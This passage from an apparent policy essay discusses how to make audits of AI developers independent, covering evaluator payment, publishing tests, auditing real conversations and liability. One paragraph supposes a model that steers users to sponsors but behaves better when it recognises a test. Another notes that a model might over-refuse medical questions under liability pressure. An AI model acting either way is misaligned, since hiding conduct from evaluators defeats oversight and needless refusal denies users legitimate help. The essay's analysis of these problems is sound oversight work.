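The auditor's own fee needs the same protection. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's arrangements with issuer-pays ratings. It proposes paying evaluators for completing agreed stages, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

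### Publishing every test

If a developer had to publish every test it commissioned, it could not hide bad results. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their question, methods and model version before testing begins, and explain any later changes. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. Singh and colleagues propose making every score on a public ranking permanent and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

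Developers test unfinished models constantly, and having to publish every result could discourage them from testing or reveal secrets to rivals and attackers. So the rule could be limited to outside tests whose results a developer is free to advertise. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to an oversight body and a short statement of the scope, result and limitations to the public.

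A developer could still rehearse in-house with similar questions and commission the official test only for its best variant. Fresh questions in the official test would remove the advantage of luck. If the best of 27 identical variants had scored 21 points too high in rehearsal, its expected error on the new questions would be zero. But fresh questions of the same kind would not help if the developer had trained the model for that kind of test, so evaluators would also have to vary the tasks.

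### Scoring real advice

A sample of real conversations would provide better evidence than any set of test questions. Suppose an auditor examines 2,500 shopping conversations in which a sponsor sold one of the products and 2,500 similar ones in which no sponsor did. If the model recommended a clearly inferior product in 12 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second, the gap would be 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

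√(0.12 × 0.88/2,500 + 0.08 × 0.92/2,500) = 0.85 points.

Chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

Auditing real conversations also helps catch models that behave differently when they detect a test. Suppose a model steers users to a sponsor in 20 per cent of ordinary conversations but only 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises four tests in five, an auditor who relies on tests will measure a rate of 5.6 per cent. A sample of past conversations would show the full 20 per cent, provided the model had no sign at the time that an auditor might read them.

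Privacy is the strongest argument against this remedy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Using only conversations that people volunteer would protect their privacy, but they might leave out the sensitive ones, where bad advice does the most harm. Auditors could instead work inside the developer's systems and take out only totals. Kalkar and colleagues propose controlled environments of this kind to protect companies' secrets, and Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share. Users would still have to trust the auditor, and some would reasonably refuse.

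Outcomes can also take too long to arrive. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading developers, so after a year an auditor might be judging a model six versions old. The auditor could check shopping advice against that day's prices and specifications. Advice about investments or health would take longer to check, and the auditor would learn more from the results about the company's habits than about its current model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the conditions behind them change.

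### Letting someone else assign the auditor

Kalkar and colleagues mainly propose a compulsory fund, partly modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. AI companies would pay into the fund, and its administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but could not pick a friendlier one. Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to supervise auditors, but they don't recommend a way to pay the auditors because there is little evidence on what works. Members of both groups work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, and these organisations would probably gain from compulsory audits.

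Money need not be the main obstacle to independent audits. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, roughly twice the £66 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the annual funding of the UK's AI Security Institute. A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix, and many evaluators share friends and opinions with the developers' staff. An administrator could assign only the independent auditors available, so compulsory audits would have to expand gradually.

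Even an independent auditor needs the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats. Assigning auditors would therefore do little unless the law also gave them a right to the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator with binding powers settle disputes over access.

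Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers as another possible payer for audits. Unlike the life insurers that gained from generous private ratings, an insurer that covers legal claims against a developer loses money if an auditor misses a fault. But it would care only about faults that lead to claims, and users rarely sue over bad advice they haven't noticed.

### Making developers liable

A user who overpays by $20 won't sue, so liability would depend on regulators or on lawsuits that combine many small losses. Liability could also make advice worse. Rating agencies seem to have responded to the threat of lawsuits by issuing lower ratings and more false warnings, and an AI developer might respond by making its model refuse medical questions or add too many caveats to every answer.

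A narrower rule would avoid much of this by making developers liable for hiding a sponsor's influence, but not for honest advice that turned out badly. Developers would then gain little legal protection from being overly cautious. A court would still need proof of what the developer had done, which an auditor with access to internal records could supply.

Some American lawmakers have instead linked audits to legal protection, as Kalkar and colleagues' survey of state and federal measures shows. Under a Connecticut law of May 2026, companies whose systems pass an approved evaluator's assessment can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A draft federal bill would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, much as an American securities rule once shielded rating agencies.

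Such protection may persuade more companies to accept audits and more evaluators to offer them. It could also create something like the "regulatory license" that Partnoy described, because companies would want an evaluator's approval for its value in court, whether or not users believed it. If companies can also choose among the approved evaluators, the most lenient one will be able to sell the most approvals.
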